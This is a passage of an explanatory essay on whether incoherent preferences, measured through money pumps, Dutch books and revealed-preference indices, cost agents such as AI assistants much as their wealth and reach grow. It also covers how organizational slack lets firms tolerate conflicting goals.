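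Laibson applies the same idea to money pumps. His example is a consumer who has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Each day she gives all later days half weight. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts she consumes on the three days, her preferences are:

Today: ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃)

Tomorrow: ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃

Today she gives the second and third days equal weight and expects to do the same tomorrow, but tomorrow she will care twice as much about the second day as the third. The table gives her planned consumption on the three days, first when she faces a single trader and then when many traders compete for her business.

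| | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader offers her a more even split of the last two days, at a price that leaves her just willing to accept. The next day she wants more at once, and he charges her again to reverse the trade. She ends up with less on every day than she had at the start, and has lost almost 6% of her total. When traders compete, they bid the price down until she can exchange units one for one. She still changes her mind, but she ends up where she started. Laibson also shows that a consumer who foresaw her own impatience would be safe even from the single trader.

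Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version of this result in *Safety in Markets*. In a competitive market, no consumer of this kind makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. Preferences that would otherwise lead people to trade themselves into poverty could therefore be common among people whom competition protects. This undermines the argument economists sometimes make that such preferences must be rare because we rarely see people ruin themselves this way.

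The theorem assumes that the value the consumer places on one day's consumption doesn't depend on what she consumes on other days, although *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative condition. It also assumes that trading is free. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that with transaction costs, money pumps become plausible again for people who mispredict their own behaviour. The consumer in the example has consistent preferences on any given day, which then change overnight, so the example doesn't cover an agent whose preferences run in a circle at a single moment.

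Competition can also leave people worse off without anyone pumping them. Suppose the same consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. In a competitive market she again consumes 3, 2 and 1. Her total is still 6 and no trader has profited, but by her preferences on each of the three days, she is worse off than if she had never traded.

Hidden fees are a more familiar problem. In a model by Laibson and Xavier Gabaix, some bank customers don't foresee the fees on their accounts. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers pay $90 a year in unexpected fees, and the other half avoid the fees with $10 worth of effort. Competition drives the price of an account down to $55, because the fees bring in an average of $45 per customer. The naive customers pay $145 in all, while for the careful ones the total is $65, counting their effort. An honest bank could charge a flat $100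 and warn everyone about its rivals' fees. But a naive customer who understood the warning would do better to stay with their current bank and avoid the fees, so the honest bank would gain nothing by educating them, and the fees survive.

*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler 2008) studies people who decide whether to buy a lottery by looking at someone who has already bought it, and buy if that person did well. It shows that such people can be exploited in a market through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. These buyers and the naive bank customers misjudge what they are buying, whereas Laibson's consumer knows what every trade will give her and is wrong only about herself. Competition should therefore help an AI agent more if it has odd preferences but understands the goods and prices than if it is easily misled about them.

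### Whether the agent has reason to reform

Where competition doesn't protect it, an incoherent agent may lose resources repeatedly. Its makers could then repair it, or coherent competitors could displace it. It might also reform itself, but AI Impacts, on a page written mainly by Grace, argues that this would require something like four conditions:

1. The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in how a large number of preferences fit together.
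2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to make the problem a priority.
3. The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become coherent.
4. The agent is able to change its own preferences.

Humans often don't meet all four conditions. Grace notes that people stubbornly keep the Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but adds that this is weak evidence about machines, which have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long. Developers might meet the conditions on an agent's behalf. The owner of the assistant bot doesn't want to waste $1 a week, and can have the bot fixed whatever it prefers. But the owner would want a bot that shares their wishes, so it would become more coherent only as far as those wishes are coherent.

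The third condition raises a puzzle, though it sounds trivial. The academic who goes round the dean's circle approves of every trade and believes the $60 bought three improvements. AI Impacts points out that an agent in this position could infer that losing money is good, since the loss consists of exchanges that are each good. Grace says in a footnote to her essay that it isn't clear that a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

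If the dean charged nothing, the puzzle would be hard to answer, because the academic could keep swapping contracts forever, each time for one they preferred, and lose only time. But the academic also values money, and after one round they are back at contract A with $60 less. They can compare that directly with where they started, and they prefer having contract A and the $60.

The academic's only preference about the round as a whole is not to go round. Their preferences for the three individual trades don't count against this. Those preferences would show that losing the $60 was an improvement only if a series of better steps had to lead to a better end, and that assumes transitivity, which the academic's preferences violate. An agent that values money therefore has a reason to avoid the round if it considers the whole series of trades rather than only the next one. Grace describes the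 assistant bot similarly. The bot wants its owner to have money, but its overall policy gives money away for nothing, so it has a reason to change the policy.

This reason doesn't tell the agent which preference to give up. Lichtenstein and Slovic have a transcript of an interview in which Sarah Lichtenstein pressed a student on exactly this point. He had chosen between two bets:

- Bet A: an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, otherwise lose 150.
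- Bet B: a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, otherwise lose 100.

He preferred to play B, but he valued A at 550 points and B at only 400. Lichtenstein talked him through a series of trades in which he bought A for 550 points, swapped it for B, and sold B back for 401. He saw at once that he had lost 149 points, and asked how many times they were going to do this.

When Lichtenstein told him he would have to value A at 399 points or less, he answered that this would be "just to make myself look rational", because the bet was worth more than that to him. He considered choosing A instead, but admitted that he would be happier playing B. After half an hour he had agreed that he might change something, but hadn't decided what. This is only one interview about imaginary trades, but it shows that someone can understand a money pump, dislike it and still not want different preferences.

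The student could have protected his points without changing his preferences by refusing to play again, and the academic can likewise send the dean away. An agent whose job is to make purchases can't protect itself so easily. If the assistant bot refused every offer from every gym, its owner would have no membership, so the bot has to weigh money against gym access more consistently or keep wasting a dollar a week.

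## Whether the cost of incoherence shrinks or grows with resources and reach

The assistant bot that mishandles gym memberships wastes $1 a week, or $52 a year, which many owners would never notice. If a million people used the same bot, together they would lose $52 million a year. So whether abundant resources make incoherence harmless depends on how the losses grow as the agent gains resources and reach. To work that out, we first need a way to measure incoherence.

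### Measuring inconsistent purchases

Economists have developed several such measures for shoppers. Suppose someone buys coffee and tea in two different weeks, at different prices:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a packet of coffee | $2 | $1 |
| Price of a packet of tea | $1 | $2 |
| What the shopper buys | 8 coffee, 4 tea | 6 coffee, 7 tea |
| What it costs | $20 | $20 |
| Cost of the other week's basket | $19 | $16 |

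In week 1, the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket and kept $1, but chose the week 1 basket. In week 2, they could have bought the week 1 basket and kept $4, but chose the week 2 basket. If their tastes didn't change, they prefer each basket to the other. Economists call the rule against such cycles, of any length, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. The preferences are "revealed" by what people buy.

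Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed the money pump index. This is the amount a trader could extract from such a shopper, divided by what the shopper spent. The trader would buy each basket in the week when it is cheaper, for $16 and $19, and sell each one for the $20 that the shopper is willing to pay. That is a profit of $5 on $40 of spending, so the index is 12.5%. Write *p* and *p*′ for the two weeks' prices, *x* and *x*′ for the two baskets, and *p*·*x* for the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*. The formula is then:

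MPI = [*p*·(*x* − *x*′) + *p*′·(*x*′ − *x*)] / (*p*·*x* + *p*′·*x*′) = (1 + 4) / 40

Under an older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, a basket counts as a rejected alternative only if it cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest fraction at which no contradiction remains. At 95%, the $19 basket no longer counts as an alternative in week 1, and the circle disappears. The index is therefore 0.95, a waste of 5%. This is lower than 12.5% because Afriat's index counts only the smallest amount that breaks the circle, the $1 in week 1, and not the $4 in week 2.

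The two measures can differ much more when the circle is longer. Echenique and colleagues construct an example with three purchases. With one choice of numbers, the shopper spends $1.20 and a trader could take 99 cents of it, yet Afriat's index shows no waste. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* also lists measures that don't involve money, such as the number of violations or the size of the largest consistent set of purchases. The amount a trader could pump also depends on the standard of consistency, since *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) discusses two notions of a money pump that correspond to two notions of utility maximization.

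Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern US city from 1991 to 1993. They divided the two years into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 of the households made inconsistent choices at least once. The index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 on a typical month's food bill of $213.

The index covers only purchases that contradict each other, so these households were not in danger of losing 6% of their whole food budget. The median household had two contradictory pairs of periods out of a possible 325. If a trader had exploited each pair once, the household would have lost roughly 6% of four periods' spending, or about 1% of its food budget for the two years. Echenique and colleagues describe the trader as fictional, and no real trader exploited these households.

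Even the 6% may be too high. The researchers used shelf prices and couldn't see every coupon a household might have used. They found that pricing errors as large as the typical coupon discount could explain all the contradictions, although their test is biased towards that conclusion. But the prices may also have exposed only some of the households' inconsistencies. When the researchers simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 contradicted themselves. A low score therefore doesn't show that a shopper has coherent preferences, or any preferences at all.

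### Measuring inconsistent beliefs

An agent's degrees of belief can also be inconsistent, which makes its preferences between bets inconsistent. Jason Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives the example of Joshua, who thinks a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads and a 20% chance of landing tails. He considers 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and also for one that pays $1 on tails. If he sells both, he collects 40 cents and has to pay out $1 however the coin lands. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book".

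Joshua's 60-cent loss depends on the size of the bet as well as on his incoherence, since he would lose $60 if the tickets paid $100. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) therefore divide the loss by the amount one side of the bet risks. Joshua risks 80 cents on each ticket, and the buyer risks 20 cents. His loss is 37.5% of what he risked and 150% of what the buyer risked. Konek divides the loss by the total both sides risked, $2, and gets 30%.

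These measures all assume an opponent who picks the best available bets. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) describes a bookmaker who has to bet on three events, exactly one of which will happen. If the bookmaker gives each event a probability of 0.5, a gambler can make a guaranteed profit of one third of the money the gambler puts up. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the total is still 1.5, but the gambler can make three sevenths by ignoring the third event. Someone who bet with this bookmaker at random would do worse and might lose money.

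In her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that becoming less incoherent is worthwhile even for people who will never be fully coherent. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of the book, summarizes her reasons. Such people will lose less to Dutch books, and some ways of becoming coherent also guarantee more accurate beliefs. For example, if Joshua raises both of his probabilities from 20% to 40%, his guaranteed loss falls from 30% of the total stakes to 10%, and if he raises them to 50%, it falls to zero.

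Konek objects that losing less to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin really does land heads 20% of the time, and has to choose between these options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 |

If he goes by his 20% for heads, he picks G, which is worth 4.6 on average, compared with 3.8 for F. If he moves to 50% for each side, nobody can make a Dutch book against him, but he now picks F and does worse. He should raise tails to 80% and leave heads alone, which would make him both coherent and right about the coin. Konek accepts Staffel's general strategy but wants to measure the practical benefit differently. His example shows that an index of exploitability can fall while an agent's decisions get worse, so a low score isn't a good reason to expect success where nobody is offering Dutch books.

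### From an index to a share of wealth

To judge whether abundance protects an agent, we need its loss share, which is what it loses through incoherence in a period divided by everything it has. None of these indices measures that. The shopper's 12.5% is a share of $40, and Joshua's 30% is a share of the money in two bets. The following calculation illustrates the loss share with invented numbers.

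Suppose an agent with wealth *W* makes *n* losing trades a year. In each one it stakes an amount *s* and loses a fraction *e* of it. Each trade then costs *e* × *s*, and a year's trades cost *n* times as much, so:

loss share ≈ *n* · *e* · *s* / *W*

The coffee and tea shopper could lose $5, an eighth of their $40 stake. If they had $50,000 and lost $5 this way ten times a year, their loss share would be 0.1%. The formula is approximate because wealth changes during the year, but the error matters only when the losses are large.

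If an agent's stakes stay the same size as it gets richer, its losses from incoherence become a smaller share of its wealth. A thousand one-dollar losses are 0.1% of $1 million but only 0.0001% of $1 billion. An agent with $1 billion would have to lose a dollar about every three seconds to lose 1% of its wealth in a year. People who say that a rich agent can afford to be incoherent usually have this case in mind, and they are right about it.

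If the stakes are proportional to wealth, *W* cancels out of the formula and being rich doesn't help. An agent that loses 0.1% of its wealth on each trade has 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its starting wealth left after 1,000 trades, whether it started with $1 million or $1 billion.

An investment fund that always puts the same fraction of its money into each trade is in this position. So is Laibson's consumer, who kept changing her mind about how much to save and lost almost 6% of her total to a single trader. With a hundred times as much of everything, she would make the same trades at a hundred times the scale and lose the same 6%. An exploiter charges as much as the agent will pay, which is often more if the agent is rich, while a gym charges everyone the same. Losses from deliberate exploitation are therefore more likely than accidental losses to grow in proportion to an agent's wealth.

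Finally, the number of trades can grow with the agent's reach. A company may expand by running more copies of the same software, each making trades of the same size. If a thousand times as much wealth brings a thousand times as many trades, the share of wealth lost doesn't fall. The table starts with an agent that has $1 million and loses $1 on each of 1,000 trades a year, and shows what happens if its wealth grows to $1 billion.

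| What grows a thousandfold with wealth | Trades a year | Loss per trade | Loss share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stakes nor trades | 1,000 | $1 | 0.0001% |
| Stakes only | 1,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Trades only | 1,000,000 | $1 | 0.1% |
| Both | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | about 63% |

The formula gives a loss of 100% in the last row, but if the stakes stay proportional to the agent's remaining wealth, each loss is smaller than the one before and the agent would have about 37% left. More generally, if stakes are proportional to *W*ᵃ and the number of trades to *W*ᵇ, the loss share is proportional to *W*ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹. Getting richer reduces it only if *a* + *b* is less than 1. For example, an agent that becomes a hundred times richer while its stakes and its number of trades both grow tenfold loses the same share as before.

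Greater reach might also create new inconsistencies. Among 10 goods there are 120 sets of three that could form a circle, and among 100 goods there are 161,700. If a fixed proportion of these sets were circular and each one cost the agent money, the losses would grow far faster than the number of goods. The increase appears much slower in the supermarket data. When Echenique and colleagues extended their search from circles of two purchases to circles of up to four, the number of possible circles per household rose from 325 to 95,225, but the average number of contradictions they found rose only from three to six.

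Richer households in their data also had lower scores than poorer ones, as one would expect if losses grow more slowly than spending. But the richer households might simply have chosen more carefully, and differences in grocery budgets are tiny compared with the difference between $1 million and $1 billion. For an AI agent, the number of trades seems the most likely part of the formula to grow, because software is easy to copy and every copy has the same flaw. Someone who found a way to take $1 from one copy could then try it on all the others.

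Losing a constant share of its resources to incoherence needn't ruin an agent. An agent that earns 5% a year and loses 0.1% this way still gets richer, although it may fall behind competitors that lose nothing.

### Small errors near the best choice

Economists have another reason to think that people lose little through small departures from rationality. In 1985, George Akerlof and Janet Yellen called behaviour near-rational if it falls short of the best choice but the person loses very little by it. Suppose a firm's profit at price *P* is 100 − (*P* − 10)², so that it earns the most, $100, at a price of $10. At $11 it earns $99, and at $10.50 it earns $99.75, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

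This happens with any smooth payoff *U*, because the payoff curve is flat at its peak. If *x*\* is the best choice and *d* a small error:

*U*(*x*\* + *d*) ≈ *U*(*x*\*) + ½ *U*″(*x*\*) *d*²

The linear term in *d* is zero because the slope at the peak is zero. *U*″ is negative there, so the loss grows with the square of the error.

Behavior that causes only small losses for an agent can still have large effects on everyone else. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* considers firms that expand hiring and production whenever demand rises. The policy is near-rational for each firm, but if some fraction of firms follow it, changes in demand can change the whole economy's output. If all firms were fully rational, only prices would change.

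A money pump doesn't fit this pattern. The academic's preferences among the three contracts are circular, so there is no best choice to be close to. Each time round the dean's circle costs the academic $60. If the dean asks for bribes of $10, each round costs half as much, not a quarter, and he can recover the difference by going round twice. By contrast, the firm with the wrong price loses a dollar in each period, and nobody can make it lose money faster.

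Joshua's beliefs about the coin show how the two kinds of loss differ. Setting aside what he knows about the coin's bias, suppose he gives heads and tails 40% each, 10 percentage points below the nearest coherent beliefs. A Dutch book costs him 10% of the total stakes. If he gives them 49% each, both the error and the loss are a tenth as large, and he loses 1%. But the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate beliefs, adds up the squared errors. His penalty is 0.52 at 40%, 0.5002 at 49%, and 0.5 at 50%, so reducing his error to a tenth reduces the excess penalty to a hundredth. Konek argues that scores of this kind are reasonable measures of how well beliefs guide action, as well as of accuracy. If so, small inconsistencies in belief do very little harm in ordinary decisions, but an opponent who chooses the bets can make them much more expensive.

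An agent with circular preferences can still lose little if it is almost indifferent between the options. It might then pay only a cent for each swap, which makes *e* very small. But near-indifference doesn't limit *n*, the number of times the agent goes around the cycle.

### Losses that matter to the agent

The share of its wealth that an agent loses doesn't measure how much worse off it is by its own preferences. Suppose an AI system has $1 billion and its only goal is to keep a museum at the right temperature for a year, which costs $1 million. It could waste $900 million through trades and still achieve its goal. The loss wouldn't make it worse off in this sense, so the trades wouldn't count as a money pump. The system would have no reason to change, though the museum's owner would object. A more cautious system might keep the extra money in case the heating broke down, but each further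 million would add less to its confidence.

An agent that values every further unit of something is in a different position. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, takes an example from a psychology experiment in 2000. Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny, or spend it on other things the hospital needs. Most of the subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives him a budget of $100 million and a list of options:

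- $10,000 to train nurses in hygiene, which will save an expected 100 lives.
- $100,000 for a dialysis machine, which will save 3 lives.
- $1,000,000 for Johnny's liver, which will save 1 life.

Suppose Robert cares only about the number of lives saved. To save as many as possible, he must choose as though he put a consistent price on a life. For instance, he might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more. If no single price fits his choices, he could save more lives by moving money from one option to another. If he pays for a liver transplant instead of ten dialysis machines at the same total cost, he misspends only 1% of his budget, but 29 more people die.

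Robert doesn't have to think about prices for this to hold, and several prices may fit his choices equally well. Options too large for his budget are exceptions, since he can't spend $200 million however many lives it would save. He also doesn't have to value every life equally, as long as he weighs children against old people at a consistent rate. If the rate is inconsistent, he can lose lives and get nothing in return, as the trader in Yudkowsky's fruit example lost apples.

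If Robert could afford everything on the list, he would buy both the liver and the dialysis machines, and no one would die because of his inconsistency. But he would need enough money for every good use he could find, and even a very rich agent with large ambitions may not have that much. As his budget grows, he also moves on to less effective options, so each wasted dollar would have done less good. Wasting $1 million means two fewer lives saved when saving the next life costs $500,000, but only a fifth of a life fewer on average when it costs $5 million. The damage from wasting a fixed amount may therefore shrink as he gets richer, but it reaches zero only when there are no more lives he could save.

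Real spending on safety is also inconsistent. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues, compared 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. The median cost was $42,000 per year of life saved. Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

In 1996, Tengs and John Graham estimated how many years of life were lost to this unevenness, using the 185 interventions for which they had national figures. Tengs described the results in a 1997 report for the NCPA, a policy institute. The interventions cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The same money could have saved about 1,230,000 years if spent in the most effective way. For example, moving $45,000 a year from emission controls at phosphorus plants to screening newborns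 for sickle cell anemia would save 192 years of life. Based on the cost she gives for the emission controls, the plant workers would lose about three days of life in total.

The study estimated that 60,200 more people would be saved each year. Heinzerling (2002) argues in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that this estimate is unreliable. The government had never put into effect 79 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185 interventions, yet Tengs said the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unimplemented. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 of the 79 as at least partly in force, and it moved money from them to better uses. But it couldn't have moved money that firms weren't spending. Tengs replied that experts had judged some of these measures to be partly implemented even though nobody required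 them, but Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would volunteer for such expensive controls.

Heinzerling also objects that the study ignores every benefit except lives saved. Pollution controls also prevent illness and protect wildlife, so a government that cares about these things can reasonably pay more for each life they save. And the spending came from many agencies, firms and hospitals, each of which might have been consistent on its own. The figure of 60,200 therefore probably overstates the number of lives lost to inconsistency. But the gap between $236 per year of life for sickle cell screening and $5.4 million for the phosphorus plants is too wide for small corrections to remove. A country as rich as the United States can keep spending this way without putting itself at risk, but the same money could save many more lives.

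### The cost of reform

Abundance also makes it easier to afford repairs to incoherent preferences. Suppose an agent loses $1,000 a year to an inconsistency that would cost $5,000 to find and repair. The repair pays for itself in five years whether the agent has $1 million or $1 billion, but it takes 0.5% of the poorer agent's wealth and only 0.0005% of the richer one's. A poor agent might have to put off a repair it knows is worthwhile, which a rich agent would never have to do.

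A wealthier agent has more reason to make the repair only if its losses have grown with its wealth. If the agent with $1 billion loses $1 million a year, the same repair pays for itself in two days. So an agent is most likely to leave an inconsistency alone when it loses little money from it, and has both the means and a strong reason to fix one whose losses grow with its wealth.

This assumes that the repair takes no more resources for a large agent than for a small one, which may be too optimistic. A larger agent makes more kinds of choices, and the number of ways they can conflict grows very quickly. Echenique and colleagues calculate that 26 purchases could form about 4 × 10²⁵ circles. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* that computing a shopper's average or median index is impractical with large amounts of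 data. But there are fast ways to check whether a set of purchases contains any contradiction. An agent with plenty of computing power could therefore check its own records regularly, although it would find only the contradictions that past prices had exposed.

An AI agent with abundant resources would still have to decide which preference to give up and whether the effort was worth it. Staffel points out that the mental energy needed to become coherent might do more good elsewhere. Robert could save 29 people by comparing costs per life for an afternoon. The system that looks after the museum would gain nothing from the same exercise, even if it cost only a penny.

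## How slack lets organizations live with inconsistent demands

Business firms often avoid choosing among their conflicting aims, and spare money helps them do it. The best-known account is *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which Richard Cyert and James March wrote that "people (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who want different things and take part only while they get enough of what they want.

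March argued that executives can't settle these conflicts by paying everyone to pursue a single goal, and have to act as political brokers instead. They often hold a coalition together with promises about policy. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, gives the example of a business school dean who wins over most of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. If the next dean needs the accountants' votes, the school may reverse direction even though no one in it has changed their mind.

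Organizational slack is what a coalition's members receive beyond what it takes to keep them. If an engineer would stay for $80,000 and the firm pays $90,000, the extra $10,000 is slack. Spare staff, easy deadlines or a full warehouse can also be slack. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, notes that Cyert and March didn't think anyone creates slack on purpose. It builds up through bargaining when money is plentiful, and the firm can draw on it in an emergency.

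### How conflicts stay unresolved

Slack works together with three other habits, one of which is that each department solves its own problem and ignores everyone else's. *Content and process* describes a study by Joseph and Wilson of Motorola, where two units with different technologies competed for the same customers and corporate money. Separating the units let each concentrate on its own technology, even though their markets overlapped.

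Managers also attend to a firm's goals one at a time, dealing with whichever target they are missing before moving on to the next. The organizational researcher Henrich Greve describes this as treating goals as constraints to satisfy in order of priority, rather than weighing them against each other. This saves thought and argument, but it can easily lead a firm to undo its own work. It might spend money to meet a quality target in the spring, then cut costs in the autumn and let quality fall again.

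The targets are only "acceptable" levels. A sales department that has to sell as much as possible will always want more from the factory, but one that has to sell 1,000 units a week can stop there. The firm can then use whatever it has beyond what it needs to meet every target to cover demands that don't fit together.

### A factory with a full warehouse

Suppose a factory makes ten models of washing machine. Each week its one production line produces 1,000 machines, and customers buy 100 of each model. The sales manager wants to offer all ten models. The production manager wants to make one model for a full week before switching to the next, because each changeover costs $1,000.

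Both can have what they want if the warehouse is big enough. After a model's week on the line, 900 of its machines are in stock, and customers buy them over the next nine weeks. The average stock is 450 machines per model, or 4,500 in all. If storing a machine costs $100 a year, the stock costs $450,000 a year, and 52 changeovers add $52,000.

| | Models | Changeovers a year | Machines in stock | Cost a year |
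|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers get their way | 10 | 52 | 4,500 | $502,000 |
| Production gives way | 10 | 173 | 1,350 | $308,000 |
| Sales gives way | 5 | 52 | 2,000 | $252,000 |

If production concedes, the factory makes each model every three weeks instead of every ten, and if sales concedes, it drops half the models. The last row assumes that customers would buy one of the other five, which the sales manager doubts.

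The machines sell for $500 each, which brings in $26 million a year. After $24.4 million of other costs, the firm makes about $1.1 million, above its target of $1 million. Everyone has met their target, so nobody has reason to ask whether the full warehouse is worth the money. If the production manager would have stayed in the job with 173 changeovers a year, the extra $194,000 that long runs cost is slack.

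Then prices fall by 1%. The firm loses $260,000 in revenue and its profit drops to $838,000. It could get back above $1 million if either manager gave way, so it has to decide whether variety or long runs matter more. Until now it had no preference between the last two rows of the table, much as Thornley's egg owner had none between the egg and the album, and it didn't need to form one while it had money to spare.

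An owner who hated changeovers might coherently choose a full warehouse, even though it is expensive. The incoherence is clearer if the firm has a second, identical plant where the finance manager has more influence and insists on low stock. This plant makes every model every week, with 520 changeovers a year and 450 machines in stock. Together, the plants have 572 changeovers a year and 4,950 machines in stock. If both made each model every three weeks, they would have 347 changeovers a year and 2,700 machines in stock.

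The firm is therefore following a dominated strategy. It could have both fewer changeovers and less stock, which would be better whichever of the two it cares about more. No outsider is exploiting the firm, and each plant is doing what its most influential manager wants. The two plants waste about $450,000 a year this way, less than 1% of their combined revenue, so a firm with comfortable profits could continue for a long time.

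### Boards that vote in circles

A group can also contradict itself when its members make every decision together. Alice, Bob and Carol's votes rank plans X, Y and Z in a circle, so each plan loses to another. Bales, who credits the point to Phil Trammell, took the success of companies whose boards decide by vote as a sign that these circles do little harm or that voting is worth the risk.

Circles may also be rare. Each director can rank three plans in six ways, so three directors can have 216 combinations of rankings. Only 12 of these, just under 6%, produce a circle. Real directors don't rank plans at random, and if they mostly agree about what is good for the company, circles will be rarer still. Companies could then do well with majority voting even if each circle is quite harmful.

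If the company can afford all three plans, the directors don't have to choose between them, so it doesn't matter that their votes might go round in a circle. The circle can become a problem when the company can afford only one plan and the directors have to vote. *Content and process* makes the similar point that projects with different goals can coexist when they compete less for resources.

But spare money also gives the directors something new to fight over. Suppose they have $90,000 to divide by majority vote. Alice and Bob agree to take $45,000 each. Carol then offers Bob $50,000 if he will let her have the other $40,000. Alice responds by offering Carol an even split, which leaves Bob with nothing and a reason to make his own offer. Whatever the division, some two directors could both get more by agreeing on a different one, so the voting has no natural end.

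### What happens when the money runs out

If slack lets firms avoid these decisions, inconsistent demands should persist in good times and force a decision in bad ones. According to *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2006), Cyert and March thought that successful firms tend to accumulate slack and so feel scarcity less. *Camping on Seesaws* (Hedberg, Nystrom and Starbuck, 1976) cites several studies as evidence that organizations let slack build up as they grow richer, then pursue savings aggressively when money runs short.

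A good test would follow the same firms through good and bad years, measuring both their slack and how much their managers disagree. For a long time, researchers rarely measured even the slack. In 1981, Bourgeois pointed out that various writers had claimed that slack reduces conflict between goals or promotes office politics, usually without trying to measure slack. He proposed calculating it from a firm's financial accounts.

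*An examination of the relationship between financial slack and organizational strategy*, a study of two industries, found no significant relationship between Bourgeois's measures of relative slack and firms' strategies, though it did find one for measures of absolute slack. Firms with a lot of slack also didn't necessarily have more varied strategies than similar firms with little. These results are mildly discouraging for the theory, but the study compared strategies across firms, and a firm with an ordinary strategy can still have departments that want incompatible things.

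There is better evidence that firms attend to goals in turn. *Content and process* reports that Greve (2008) and Stevens and colleagues (2015) found that firms react to missing a less important target only when they are meeting a more important one. This fits the theory, but it also means a struggling firm may neglect a conflict that a comfortable one would have time to deal with.

For airlines, safety and profit conflict, at least in the short term, because replacing aircraft models with poor safety records is expensive. Yet Gaba and Greve found that airlines respond more strongly to safety problems when profits are low. Their explanation is that managers who are failing on several goals start to worry about the company's survival, and an accident could put it out of business.

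A study by Rowley and colleagues suggests the opposite for a less important goal. Among firms that receive public ratings of their governance, those with both poor profits and a poor rating were the least likely to adopt the practices that the rating rewards. They seem to have set the rating aside while they dealt with profits. In both studies scarcity changed which goal got priority, but neither shows that managers worked out how much of one goal to give up for another. The washing machine firm could likewise respond to falling prices by siding with whichever manager argues more forcefully, then reverse its decision a year later.

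Desai's work on boards is closer to Cyert and March's idea. He argued that top managers can follow their own priorities in ordinary periods, but that poor results bring in the board and force them to compromise. But trouble doesn't reliably make firms change. Pitelis notes that Cyert and March expected less successful firms to innovate more, because problems would make them search for solutions, and that the evidence available at the time didn't support this.

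Growth does not reliably prevent conflict either. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988) studied eight microcomputer firms in an industry where demand was growing by double digits, and found that politics among the executives arose mainly where power was centralized. Eight firms are too few to rule out an effect of money, but the result suggests that who makes the decisions can matter at least as much as the amount of money available.

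Firms might also tolerate disagreement because it does them little harm, in which case they need no slack to cover it. *The Lack of Consensus About Strategic Consensus* (Kellermanns, Walter and colleagues, 2005) reviewed research on whether firms do better when their managers agree about strategy. Some studies found that they do, some found partial support and some found none. In one of these studies, Bourgeois (1980) found that firms performed better when top managers agreed about goals and worse when they agreed about conditions outside the firm, while agreement about methods made no difference. Kellermanns and colleagues think the results conflict largely because researchers defined and measured agreement differently.

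Hedberg and colleagues go further and argue that some inconsistency is useful. They cite a study of 21 companies that found no evidence that agreement about objectives was associated with better financial results. In their view, contradictory assignments can prompt people to question old habits, and duplicated tasks can serve as experiments. They ask, "Why behave more consistently than one's world does?" This is a reasonable defence of trying several things at once, but it applies to the two washing machine plants only if somebody compares their results and learns from them.

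### Slack as waste

Many economists see slack as a sign that managers are spending the owners' money on themselves. They would say the production manager in the washing machine factory has arranged an easy life at a cost of $194,000 a year. Cyert and March's definition partly supports this view, because it defines slack as more than the firm needs to pay. Slack could then simply be one source of X-inefficiency, the gap between a firm's actual costs and the lowest it could achieve.

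*The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* (Bradley et al., 2010) describes both this view and the opposing one, that slack helps people cooperate, lets them experiment and protects the firm from shocks. The two views imply different results when an owner removes the slack. If the slack was only waste, the production manager grumbles and changes models more often, and profits rise. But the $194,000 could easily be a buffer as well, in which case the sales and production managers start fighting over the range of models, and the firm may lose one of the managers or spend months on the argument.

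Studies of profits don't settle whether slack helps organizations. *The organizational slack and performance relationship* found that groups of firms with more slack outperformed groups with less. But success produces slack, so the better performance may have come first. *Content and process* also cites work that found a curved relationship between slack and performance.

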